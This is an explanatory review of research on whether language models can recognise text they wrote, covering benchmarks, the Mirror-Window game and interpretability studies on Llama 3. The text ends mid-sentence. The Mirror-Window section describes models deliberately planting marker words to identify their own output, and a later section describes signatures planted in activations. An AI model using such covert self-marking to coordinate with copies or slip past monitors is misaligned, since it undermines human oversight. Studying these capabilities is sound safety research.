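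Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. GPT-4's average confidence that it was the author was below 20% for every source, including itself, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged above 70% for every source. GPT-4 still scored well because the researchers compared its confidence for its own summary with its confidence for another source's, instead of counting its yes-or-no answers. For example, if a model gives a 4% chance that it wrote its own summary and a 2% chance that it wrote another model's, it would answer "no" to both, but its score would be 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

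*Know Thyself?* tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each was then asked whether it had written each text. At either length, only 100 of the 1,000 texts were by the model being asked, so answering "no" every time would have been right 90% of the time.

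That baseline is very hard to beat. Take a model with X = 1, which would find its own text in a pair 76% of the time. On single texts, it claims those whose score is above some cut-off. An even-handed model would put the cut-off halfway between the average scores of its own texts and the others', while a cautious one would put it much higher:

| How the model answers | Own texts claimed | Others' texts claimed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
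|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| X = 1, even-handed | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| X = 1, cautious | 16% | 2% | 90% | 57% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on the other texts, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. With the best cut-off, this model's ordinary accuracy would reach only 90.1%. A model can therefore have a real but modest ability to recognise its own text and still fail to beat the baseline.

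The ten models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. Their F1 scores were no better, staying below 30% for all ten. But the model in the example could reach an F1 of only about 34%, so the scores are better evidence against strong recognition than against weak recognition.

St. Amand and colleagues used balanced accuracy and told the models that half the texts were their own. Most still scored close to 50% on single texts, so the 90% baseline isn't the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score on pairs, with about 80% or more on all four kinds of text, but ranked eighth on single texts. GPT-4.1 did well in both formats. Balanced accuracy prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but it can still understate a biased model's ability. In the last row of the table, the cautious model scores 57% even though it has the same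 ability as the even-handed one.

### Naming the author

*Know Thyself?* also asked the models to choose each text's author from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Only five ever named themselves on the shorter texts, and four on the longer ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it got its own texts right without having to recognise them.

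Models from the GPT and Claude families wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on shorter texts and 97.7% on longer ones. This may be because of those families' reputation. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models and credited them with the best writing. Davidson and colleagues found the same habit, except that their models claimed good texts as their own instead of attributing them to a famous name.

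Naming the author also requires a model to identify itself by name, so a model could recognise its own style well and still fail this test. All the models could identify their own family except GLM 4.5, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, which identified itself as Claude in half of its answers. The models had more trouble with exact names. GPT-5 sometimes rejected "gpt-5" as a fake option, on the mistaken grounds that OpenAI hadn't released such a model.

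The reasoning also supports the view that some denials come from caution. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". In another case it noticed a distinctive phrase, "not merely X but Y", but wrongly attributed the text to Claude. Gemini had written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the test.

### Greetings, refusals and length

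On a few of the security questions, some models found their own answers more than 90% of the time, though no more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any single question. The reason for success was sometimes obvious, as those answers often had a distinctive opening, an unusual layout or a refusal to answer. Llama 3 70B, for example, tended to compliment the user or express excitement about the question. Using such features is a form of recognition, because they are part of how a model writes, but it may not work on plainer text.

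Refusals affected the later study too. GPT-OSS 120B refused most of the sensitive questions, and it recognised its own replies to them much better when judging single texts than when choosing from pairs. St. Amand and colleagues think that when the model had to compare two replies, it couldn't judge how often it refused.

Models can also be influenced by length when they pick out their own text. Panickssery and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two sets of highlights, with no mention of authorship. When they then asked it which set it had written, its score fell from 0.48 to 0.17. It had probably kept choosing the longer text, which was usually someone else's. Davidson and colleagues limited answers to 100 or 250 words to reduce this effect, but the weaker models still preferred the stronger models' answers. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length.

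Longer texts should be easier to recognise because they contain more evidence of their author, but length can also strengthen a model's biases. In the security-question experiment, Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, and both preferences were stronger when the answers were longer. In *Know Thyself?*, average accuracy on the yes-or-no question was about ten percentage points lower for the longer texts than for the shorter ones. Much of that drop seems to come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that mostly answered "yes" to the longer texts. The lowest accuracy for any model on those texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would get by always answering "yes". If that was Gemini's score, it accounts for four to eight of the ten points.

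Length was also a problem in another kind of test. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one model wrote a story, a second model changed part of it, and the first had to find the change. Across 36,000 stories and six leading models, accuracy was consistently above chance. It varied a good deal with the pair of models, and model A might spot model B's edits more easily than B spotted A's. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and the models found changes near the beginning or end hardest to locate.

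A long story has more places to search, which may explain part of the fall. The task also differs from recognising a whole text, because hundreds of words in the original style surround the edit. A reader who had never seen that model's prose could notice a sentence that doesn't fit. Zhu and colleagues show that models can detect a change of style in their own stories, but a model could do this without recognising the rest of the story as its own.

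### The Mirror-Window game

In the mirror test, a researcher secretly puts a mark on an animal's forehead and checks whether it tries to remove the mark after seeing its reflection. The Mirror-Window game adapts this idea for language models. On each turn, the model writes one word. The game then shows that word next to one from another source, under the labels "Source 1" and "Source 2". Each source keeps the same label throughout, but nobody tells the model which source it is. The model can guess once during the first 20 turns.

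The model sees the words from earlier turns but not the reasoning that led to them, so it can't look up which words were its own. It can win by judging which list of words sounds more like it, or by planning ahead and leaving itself a sign, such as a nonsense word or the message "I'm the mirror" spread over three turns. The game's designers were mainly interested in whether models would leave and recognise signs, because that requires a model to work out what it would have intended on earlier turns.

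Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason, was nearly perfect against words from a mixture of models. The designers then made the other source more and more similar to it:

| Where the other words came from | Opus 4.6 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Various models, asked for words outside the game | Nearly perfect |
| Opus itself, asked for words outside the game | Still well above chance |
| Opus's own earlier games | Still well above chance |
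| Another model continuing the style of the game | Still well above chance |
| Opus's own list, except for the latest one to three words | Chance |

OpenAI's models dropped to chance when the other words came from the same model outside the game, but Opus kept winning by paying close attention to style. In one game its words included "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence" and "Ephemeral", while the other source's included "Cascade", "Harmony" and "Velvet". Opus correctly decided that the longer, more ornate words were its own. When the other words came from its earlier games, it noticed that they didn't follow on from each other as its words in the current game did. Without reasoning, Opus did badly in that version.

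In the hardest version, the other source's list matched Opus's except for the last one to three words, which another model had written in a similar style. Style was now almost useless for telling the lists apart, but a sign left in those words would still have worked. Opus used odd, marker-like words in fewer than 10% of games, and they didn't reliably help it win. They may have helped somewhat in the harder versions, but each of those versions had only 4 to 19 of them.

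In one game, Opus wrote an unusual word, "Quizzaciously", so that it could identify its own text. The other source wrote "Petrichor". On the next turn, Opus judged the words by style instead of looking for the one it had chosen. It reasoned that "Petrichor" was more elegant and therefore more like its own writing, and guessed wrong.

GPT-5.4 with reasoning used strange words such as "zyzzyva" in more than 70% of its games, apparently on purpose, but its accuracy stayed at chance whether it used them or not. Neither it nor Opus could both leave a sign and recognise it reliably. Opus's success therefore shows that it can recognise its own typical word choices well, but there is little evidence that it marked its text deliberately. It also shows that a model can do very well on short texts if its style is distinctive enough and it has time to compare them.

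### Newer models and newer scores

The most recent benchmark, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), tests 18 models on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. Each model continues a text from its first 128 characters. It then sees its own continuation and the human author's, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In half of the task, the model says which entity it is. In the other half, it sees a new pair of texts and matches them to the two entities.

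The task comes from an earlier benchmark. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on that benchmark as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. Li and colleagues measure progress as the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score. They give a range of 22 to 46% for most abilities, including self-recognition. Chance is 50% on this task, so the average model scored between 61 and 73%. The three people who tried the task in a pilot got everything right.

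These scores are weak evidence of self-recognition. The matching half needs no self-knowledge, because the labels show which style belongs to which entity. Both halves compare the model's text only with human text, so a model could pass by identifying itself as an AI and recognising AI prose. The average score is close to what models from 2025 scored when n8programs asked them to tell AI passages from human ones. The benchmark is new, but the newest models it tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

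Newer models are generally better at choosing their own text from a pair, but this is partly because they write better. Across the four kinds of text that St. Amand and colleagues used, the correlation between a model's Arena rating and its accuracy at this task ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. When the two models in a pair had nearly equal ratings, the correlation fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. A strong model compared mostly with weaker ones can score well by picking the better text, so rising scores don't by themselves show that models are getting better at recognising their own style.

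The near-chance results from 2025 are probably out of date. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always named the right company for texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A model that can do this and can also name its own developer can usually recognise text from its own family, though perhaps not identify which member wrote it.

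## What happens inside Llama 3 when it claims or disclaims a text

Outside researchers can examine how Llama 3 arrives at its answers, which they can't do with Claude, because Meta lets anyone download Llama 3. Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading a question and answering it. Llama 3 passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 in the version with 8 billion parameters and 80 in the one with 70 billion. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. The list after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to an idea such as "I wrote this".

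### Ruling out length and predictability

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery first tested whether the small Llama 3 could recognise its own text. The model wrote news highlights, one-sentence news summaries, short texts based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of documents such as Reddit posts, all of which also had human-written versions. The researchers then showed it one text at a time, with the original instructions and source, and asked whether it had written the text. For each pair of model and human texts, they counted the model as correct if it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text, so guessing would score 50%.

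| Texts | Chat version | Base version | Rule: pick the text with lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News highlights | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Texts based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The chat version did slightly better than chance on three of the four collections, and the base version did not beat chance on any. The last column shows how well the chat version would have done by always claiming the text it found more predictable. This rule is almost perfect on the continuations, yet the model was right only 66% of the time. When it chose between two texts side by side, its choices had almost no correlation with the texts' relative perplexity, so it apparently didn't use predictability as a clue.

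Length was a bigger problem, since the model used it as a clue and its news highlights were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore cut all the texts to the same number of characters. The model could still tell its own text from human text, though mostly less accurately than before. It improved on the texts based on Wikipedia, because the human versions had been longer and its tendency to claim long texts had caused errors. But it largely lost the ability to tell its text from that of GPT, Claude and Llama 2.

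The researchers point out that chat models go through similar training, so a model that knew its own style would still find it hard to rule out other chat models' text. The result fits equally well with a model that knows only how AI assistants write in general. The later experiments compare the model's writing only with people's, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The model also needed the article and the instructions to recognise short texts as its own. Without them, it scored at chance on the highlights and the texts based on Wikipedia, and below chance (40.6%) on the one-sentence summaries. It did as well as before on continuations of about 400 tokens (65.6%), and scored 62.3% on answers to Quora questions. The wording of a long text seems to provide enough evidence. With a single sentence, recognition probably depends on whether the facts are ones the model would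 have picked from the article.

### A direction for "me"

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the difference between the model's activations when it claims a text and when it disclaims one:

1. They took 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, which it had already judged confidently and correctly.
2. They asked about each text again as a choice between A and B, varying the wording and which letter meant "me". The model got both texts right in 290 pairs.
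3. For those pairs, they averaged the activations at the end of the prompt, separately for the model's texts and the human ones, and subtracted one average from the other.
4. From the result they removed whatever pointed towards merely answering "A", "yes" or "I".

This gives a direction v, scaled to a length of 1, for each layer. Researchers can add it to an activation h at a chosen strength α, which is called steering, or erase it:

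steering: h + αv

erasing: h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far an activation h points along v. Suppose there are only two dimensions, v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (3, 1), so h·v is 2.6. Steering with α = 4 moves h to (5.4, 4.2) and raises the product to 6.6. Erasing moves h to (1.44, −1.08), where the product is 0. Subtracting v pushes the activation in the opposite direction from adding it.

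Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16, about halfway through the model. At the most effective strengths, adding the direction made the model claim every text, and subtracting it made the model disclaim them all. Steering also worked outside the multiple-choice format. When shown a news paragraph about election lawsuits, the unsteered model guessed that a journalist had written it, but with the direction added, the model answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

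The direction seems to represent more than authorship, because steering with it also made the model claim to be Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot. It doesn't simply make the model agree, though. On an unrelated yes-or-no question about names, adding it at layer 16 had no effect, and subtracting it had a modest effect at high strengths. The clean-up in the fourth step was imperfect. When the researchers asked whether the abbreviation for Maine was "Me" or "Mn" and subtracted the direction strongly enough, the model chose "Mn".

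Erasing the direction tests whether the model normally uses it, which forcing an answer in this way doesn't show. Erasing it reduced the share of texts that the chat model claimed from about half to under 30%, but didn't change its answers to unrelated questions. It had no effect on the base version. The chat model therefore relies on this direction when it claims a text, including when the claim is false.

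The direction can also change how the model reads. Ackerman and Panickssery added it only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the position where the model answers. This "colouring" changed the verdict, even when the model had to choose between text 1 and text 2 and neither answer meant "me". Without such interference, the direction seems to affect reading only slightly. When the researchers erased it from the texts, the model became less confident in the correct answer in 53 to 58% of cases, where 50% would mean no effect.

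Cheerful, chatty texts, such as a passage about donating socks, activated the direction most strongly. The texts at the other extreme included quarrelsome forum comments and dense scientific prose. Developers train assistants to write like the first group and avoid the tone of the second.

In layers 4 to 6, the model's own texts already produced activations further along the direction than human texts did, even without a question about authorship. The base version showed the same pattern. The strength of this response was related to the answer only in the chat version, and the correlations were weak, at about 0.11 for its own continuations and −0.13 for human ones. The base version thus represents something about the style but doesn't link it to itself. The chat version presumably learned that link in post-training.

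### What the larger model claims

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 about texts of only a sentence or so, with about 30 examples of each kind. The model had no special instructions when it judged them, so it answered as the Assistant.

| Text | Probability of the answer "Me" |
|---|---|
| Summaries by the same model as the Assistant | 0.85–0.88 |
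| Summaries by the same model as a librarian | 0.89 |
| Summaries by the same model as a pirate | 0.05 |
| Summaries by its base version | About as high as for its own |
| Human summaries | Near zero |
| Famous texts | Near zero |

In a separate set of 20 human summaries, the average was 0.16, so "near zero" may be a slight understatement. The gap between these summaries and the model's own text was still large.

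The Assistant disclaimed the pirate's summaries, which the same model wrote, and claimed summaries by the base version, which is a different model. Both answers are wrong if "Me" means the model that produced the text, but right if it means that the Assistant could plausibly have written it. The model therefore seems to be judging whether a text resembles the Assistant's writing, so it identifies authorship correctly only when its own text sounds like the Assistant or another writer's text doesn't.

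A one-sentence summary of a news story also leaves little room for style, so the base version's summaries may have been almost indistinguishable from the Assistant's. The smaller chat model could still tell its base version's text from its own after the researchers equalised the lengths, but that base version sometimes produced garbled text, which may have made the difference easier to detect. Longer passages by the large base model would better test whether the Assistant can tell that model's writing from its own.

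Asvin G. then varied the judge as well as the writer. Short system prompts such as "You are a pirate" gave the model 22 personas, each of which summarised 30 news articles. The 22 personas and the Assistant then judged the summaries.

Personas gave their own summaries an average "Me" probability of 0.78. No judge claimed a persona's summaries more strongly than that persona did. The personas fell into two groups, one with the Assistant and fairly ordinary voices such as the librarian, the professor and the philosopher, and another with theatrical voices such as the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare. Judges often claimed text from their own group but hardly ever from the other.

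Within the theatrical group, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. A simple measure of similarity between two styles can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

### Comparing a text with what the Assistant would write

For the Assistant's own judgements, a fairly simple measure worked well. Asvin G. compared the model's average entropy when it read a persona's text as the Assistant with its average entropy when it read the same text as that persona:

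gap = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(writer reading the text)

The gap is large for a pirate's summary because the summary is much easier to predict under the pirate prompt. Across the 22 personas, the Assistant claimed the text less as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.81). The distance between the persona's and the Assistant's activations predicted the claims slightly better (−0.88). Those activations came from layer 5 of 80, so the model represents the difference between personas very early.

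The obvious extension to other judges is to put the judge in the Assistant's place. This worked for the professor, the academic and the librarian, who resemble the Assistant, and failed for the pirate and the dragon. For the theatrical judges, a different comparison worked better, which leaves out the real writer and uses the Assistant instead:

advantage = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(judge reading the text)

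Asvin G. proposes that a persona asked "did you write this?" weighs two possibilities, that it wrote the text itself or that the Assistant did. In terms of probabilities, the comparison is

L = ln *q*(text | judge) − ln *q*(text | Assistant)

where *q*(text | judge) is the probability that the model gives the whole text when its prompt makes it the judge. A positive L favours "Me". Here are two invented sentences of 20 tokens, with the pirate as judge:

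| Writer | ln *q* as the pirate | ln *q* as the Assistant | L | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | −40 | −60 | +20 | Me |
| Librarian | −50 | −30 | −20 | Someone else |

The dragon's sentence has an average surprise of 2 nats per token when the model plays the pirate and 3 when it plays the Assistant, so the model claims the sentence as the pirate. The sentence would presumably be even more predictable if the model played the dragon, but the calculation compares only the pirate with the Assistant. The judgements can also be asymmetric, because a pirate prompt may help the model predict a dragon's text more than a dragon prompt helps it predict a pirate's.

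Perhaps the Assistant is the alternative because a persona prompt shifts the model's activations away from the Assistant's, which serve as a fixed starting point. While playing a pirate, the model could return to the Assistant by undoing that shift, but it would have no such route to a dragon that nobody has mentioned. Asvin G. did not test this idea directly.

He did test whether another persona could serve as the standard of comparison. The Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates for seven of the eight most theatrical judges. He also tried to predict the answers of a judge left out of the analysis, using the entropy measure that suited its distance from the Assistant. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.47, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

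The hypothesis predicts little about the most common case, when someone asks an ordinary chatbot whether it wrote a text. The judge is then the Assistant itself, so L is always zero. Asvin G. tried the base model as an alternative standard for the Assistant and the judges most like it, but the base model ranked between 11th and 19th.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence for the comparison is correlational, but it includes one experiment that changed the model's activations. Asvin G. steered the first 29 layers along a direction linked to entropy. Steering every token towards low entropy made the model claim all 40 test summaries, half of which people had written, with an average probability of about 0.99. Steering towards high entropy reduced the probability to about 0.05.

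But most of the effect came from the tokens *before* the summary. When he steered only the summary's own tokens, the model stopped claiming its own summaries, whichever direction he steered in. If the model were adding up likelihoods word by word, steering those tokens one way should make it claim more summaries, and steering them the other way should make it claim fewer. The experiment shows that signals related to entropy can influence the answer, but not that the model compares itself with the Assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied the same model's judgements about inserted words. Those judgements did not seem to rely on such signals, and the model apparently formed them only when it was about to answer.

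A difference in what the two studies measured may explain why this one found strong correlations with entropy when the earlier one found that perplexity hardly mattered. The persona correlations compare averages over 30 summaries per character, for characters chosen to sound very different, while Ackerman and Panickssery tried to predict individual choices. When Asvin G. measured internal entropy and surprise signals on 100 individual summaries, none had a correlation with the answer much above 0.6. The difference in model size may also matter.

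The large Llama can also name famous human authors from a few snippets. Asvin G. found that these answers emerged at the same layers and token positions as its answers about whether it wrote a text, which suggests that both rely partly on the same mechanism. Recognising its own text may therefore be ordinary author recognition, with the Assistant as one more author whose style the model has learned.

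### Evidence in the activations that never reaches the answer

A model's activations can distinguish its own text from others' even when its replies don't. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Implicit to Explicit*, showed this for three small models: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and a version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained further. Each model judged whether it had written an answer, one at a time, from a mix of its own answers and those of people, ChatGPT and the other two models. The replies averaged 39% accuracy for Qwen and 49% for both Llama and DeepSeek's model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

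Yet in Qwen's last layer, the activations for its own answers, ChatGPT's and people's formed clearly separate clusters. Zhou and colleagues used this to correct the replies:

1. From labelled examples, they found the 64 most important directions in the activations for the model's own texts, and another 64 for texts by someone else.
2. For a new text, they measured how strongly its activation projected onto each set, and attributed the text to the source with the stronger projection.
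3. They added a large push towards the word for that answer, so that the model gave it.

| Model | Replies before | After the correction | Own against human text, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.4% | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen3 8B | 48.8% | 88.0% | 98.3% |

The scores after the correction measure the accuracy of an outside classifier. The first two steps determine who wrote the text, using examples with known authors, and the third makes the model repeat the result. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as awakening an awareness that the model already has, but it would work equally well if the model did not recognise any of the clusters as its own writing. Any program that represents style in detail could probably separate these texts. The classifier built by Sun and colleagues separated the answers of five chatbots.

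Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor replies to information lost when the model converts thousands of numbers into probabilities for the next word. Some loss is unavoidable, but a yes-or-no answer needs very little information, so this doesn't explain why the model loses the information needed for that answer. A simpler explanation is that training never taught these models to connect the differences with the answer "yes". That would also explain why GPT-3.5 improved so much when Panickssery and colleagues trained it on a few hundred labelled examples.

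### Natural and planted signatures

Llama's result was the weakest of the three, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to recognise itself. A later experiment suggests that the method also contributed. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (ICML 2026), Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder had the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, summarise BBC articles in a sentence or two. They averaged its activations from a middle layer as it read each summary, and trained a simple classifier to separate its summaries from the BBC's own. The classifier was right 98.0% of the time. Removing capitals and punctuation and matching the summaries' lengths changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

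The classifier also worked on the summary alone, but perplexity didn't. Given the article, perplexity ranked one of Llama's summaries as more predictable than a human one 99.2% of the time. Without the article this fell to 47.9%, about chance, because a summary is predictable mainly when the text it summarises is known.

Ardoin and colleagues' classifier had learned to tell AI text from human text, although they call this self-recognition. When they replaced Llama's summaries with those of Mistral's Ministral model, the classifier still separated them from human summaries 98.7% of the time. If it had recognised only Llama, it would have grouped Ministral's summaries with the human ones. A classifier they trained on Ministral's activations was more selective, with 77 to 81% accuracy on summaries by three Llama models.

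The paper's headline figure of over 98% accuracy comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers planted a signature in the text. They ran two identical copies of a model and added a different random vector to each copy's activations at every token it wrote. All but 0.3% of each vector's entries were zero. This slightly changed the choice of words, much as a watermark does, and the quality of the Llama models' writing changed little. The researchers then fed the finished texts to the unmodified model and trained another classifier to tell from its activations which vector had been added.

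| Llama 3.1 8B | Planted signature? | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | No | Own or human | 98.0% accuracy |
| Same classifier, Ministral's summaries | No | AI or human | 98.7% accuracy |
| Longer texts, trained classifier | Yes | Which of two copies | 99.1% F1 |
| Longer texts, no training | Yes | Which of two copies | 84.6% accuracy |

For the last row, the researchers checked which of the two vectors the activations pointed towards more. It is surprising that this works, because the vector has to remain detectable after being turned into words and read back in. Heavy paraphrasing lowered the score without training to 77.8% and the trained classifier's score to 89.3%.

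Reading the signature requires access to a model's activations, and that model mostly has to be the same kind as the one that wrote the text. A detector based on Llama's activations was close to chance on signatures planted in Ministral's text. Ardoin and colleagues did not ask the model who had written anything in either experiment, so the high scores show what a trained classifier can read from the model's activations, not whether Llama would have claimed the texts.

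## Recognition without being asked: models predict their own text with more confidence

A model's ordinary predictions can also be used to tell its own text from other text, without asking the model who wrote it or using a classifier. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain chat models were about the next token as they read. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But those texts differ in genre and layout as well as author, so the researchers also ran a comparison in which every author answered the same questions.

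### Five models read each other's answers

The researchers gave 20 prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What is consciousness?", to five chat models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each model then read all five sets of answers, formatted as if they were its own replies. The researchers recorded the entropy of the reader's next-token prediction at every token, then averaged it for each of the 25 combinations of reader and writer.

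Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers had been the easiest for every model to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on those answers, and only the model that wrote them would have scored lowest on its own text. If each model's lowest score had fallen on one of the five sets of answers at random, the chance of all five scoring lowest on their own would have been 1 in 3,125.

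Earlier studies found that models tend to assign higher probability, and so lower perplexity, to their own text. *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs* (2023) describes Sniffer, a tool that compares a text's perplexity under several models. GPT-2's text had relatively low perplexity under GPT-2. *TRAP* (2024) found the same tendency when it compared chat models' own text with that of nine other models, although the ranges overlapped a good deal. The cross-reading experiment shows that a model is also more confident about the next word when it reads its own text.

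### Layout, character and the base model

Part of the low entropy comes from the chat layout. The researchers showed Llama each answer in three layouts, as the Assistant's reply, as a message from the user, and as plain text with no chat markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three, but the gap between its own answers and the others was largest when they appeared as the Assistant's reply.

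The default Assistant voice doesn't explain the effect either. When the researchers told all five models to play a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text, and the same was true when they all played a scientist. The researchers also had Llama write and read as eight characters. Entropy was lower when the reader's character matched the writer's, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. The Assistant also stands out in Llama's explicit claims of authorship.

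The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on these answers whichever model had written them, and layout made only a modest difference. Post-training therefore seems to create the effect. However, the "Llama" answers in this test came from the chat version, so the base version wasn't tested on its own text.

### Size and training stage

The researchers repeated the test with 11 chat models in four size classes. The effect was essentially absent near 2 billion parameters, although the paper's abstract describes it as holding across size classes. The effect grew with each step up in size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats near 70 billion. A drop of that size is like choosing among a tenth to a third fewer equally likely tokens.

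The comparison could have hidden any slight advantage the small models had in predicting their own text. The researchers compared each small model's own text with answers by the original five models, which have between 27 and 72 billion parameters. Large models' answers may be tidier and easier for any model to predict.

OLMo 3 32B allowed a comparison between stages of training, because its developers published a version from each:

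| Latest training stage | Own text in the Assistant's reply | Own text in the other two layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No advantage | No advantage |
| Example answers | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| Pairs of answers, one preferred | Lower | Lower |
| Rewards for checkable answers | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

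The first two stages of post-training use a fixed collection of answers rather than answers the model writes during training. A model therefore doesn't need to train on its own output to respond to it differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training makes the model confident when it writes as the Assistant, so its replies contain few surprises, and that text with few surprises makes the model more confident still.

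Not all models follow OLMo 3's pattern. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of average entropy, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training on example answers reduced the branching factor for stories by 42.3% and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9%. These figures describe how confident the models were as they wrote, not the gap between their own text and other models'.

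### How surprise changes confidence

To find a mechanism, Asvin G. and Lindsey changed one token at a time. They took a text, noted Llama's entropy H for the next position, and added a token that Llama considered possible, with surprise S. They then measured the new entropy, H′. They repeated this with 20 candidates for each text, from the likeliest token to much less likely ones. The results roughly fit a straight line:

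(H′ − H) / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, (S − H) / H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected under Llama's predictions, and *a* measures how strongly entropy responds to that. The constant β is the relative change when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

The researchers fitted the line for the chat version of Llama at the start of an answer, and for both the chat and base versions on web text. The value of *a* was similar in all three cases. β was near zero for both versions on web text but strongly negative in the chat format.

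Suppose that *a* is 0.3 and that β is 0 for web text and −0.2 for chat. These values are invented. Starting from an entropy of 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 2 nats in chat gives 0.3 × (2 − 1) / 1 − 0.2 = 0.1, so entropy rises by 10% to 1.1 nats. Here are the results for three different tokens:

| Surprise of the token | New entropy, web text | New entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 0.76 | 0.56 |
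| 1.0 nat | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 nats | 1.30 | 1.10 |

When a model samples its own tokens at a temperature of 1, surprise equals entropy on average, so the first term averages zero and the negative β makes entropy fall. Entropy would stay level if β were zero, but with a β of −0.2 it would fall by a fifth at each token, going from 1 nat to 0.33 nats after five tokens.

Suppose the model reads another writer's answer, in which tokens are on average 50% more surprising than expected. Entropy then changes by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2, or −5%, per token, which leaves 0.77 nats after five tokens. The model would be more than twice as uncertain as on its own text, even though no single token was very surprising. In practice, entropy can't keep falling at this rate. The researchers fitted the chat line only at the first token of an answer, and later entropy also depends on what the answer is about.

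The link between surprise and confidence exists before post-training. When the base version of Llama continued web pages at low temperatures, which favour unsurprising tokens, its entropy fell as the text got longer. At a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed about level.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found directions in Llama's activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Steering the first half of the layers towards high surprise raised the output's entropy, and steering them towards low surprise lowered it. A similar test on the directions that track entropy itself changed the output's entropy by at most 0.06 nats. So the model's response to surprise is probably one cause of the low entropy on its own text, but the researchers did not measure how much of the gap it explains.

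### Openings that don't fit the plan

A chat model's topic seems to be fixed before it writes the first word. When asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat version of Llama kept writing about the same few foods, while the base version wrote about a wider range. The same happened with seven other vague prompts, on subjects such as sports and philosophers.

The researchers then prefilled Llama's answer, meaning they supplied its first words. For example, they took the opening words "Haggis is" from Llama's description of haggis and placed them after the vague question about food. In all eight subjects, the chat version's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same words followed the request to describe haggis. The base version's entropy was lower, perhaps because the opening narrowed down the topic.

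Llama had written the opening itself in both cases, so authorship can't explain the difference. Its entropy depended on whether the words fitted the text it was about to generate.

### Reporting an inserted opening

In a separate test, the researchers told Llama there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer. Llama had to answer the question, look for signs of this, and end with the verdict "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED".

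As Llama reads, it stores numbers for each token, and its later processing can consult them. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the vague question with those for the specific one, and left the answer as it was. They did this in two situations:

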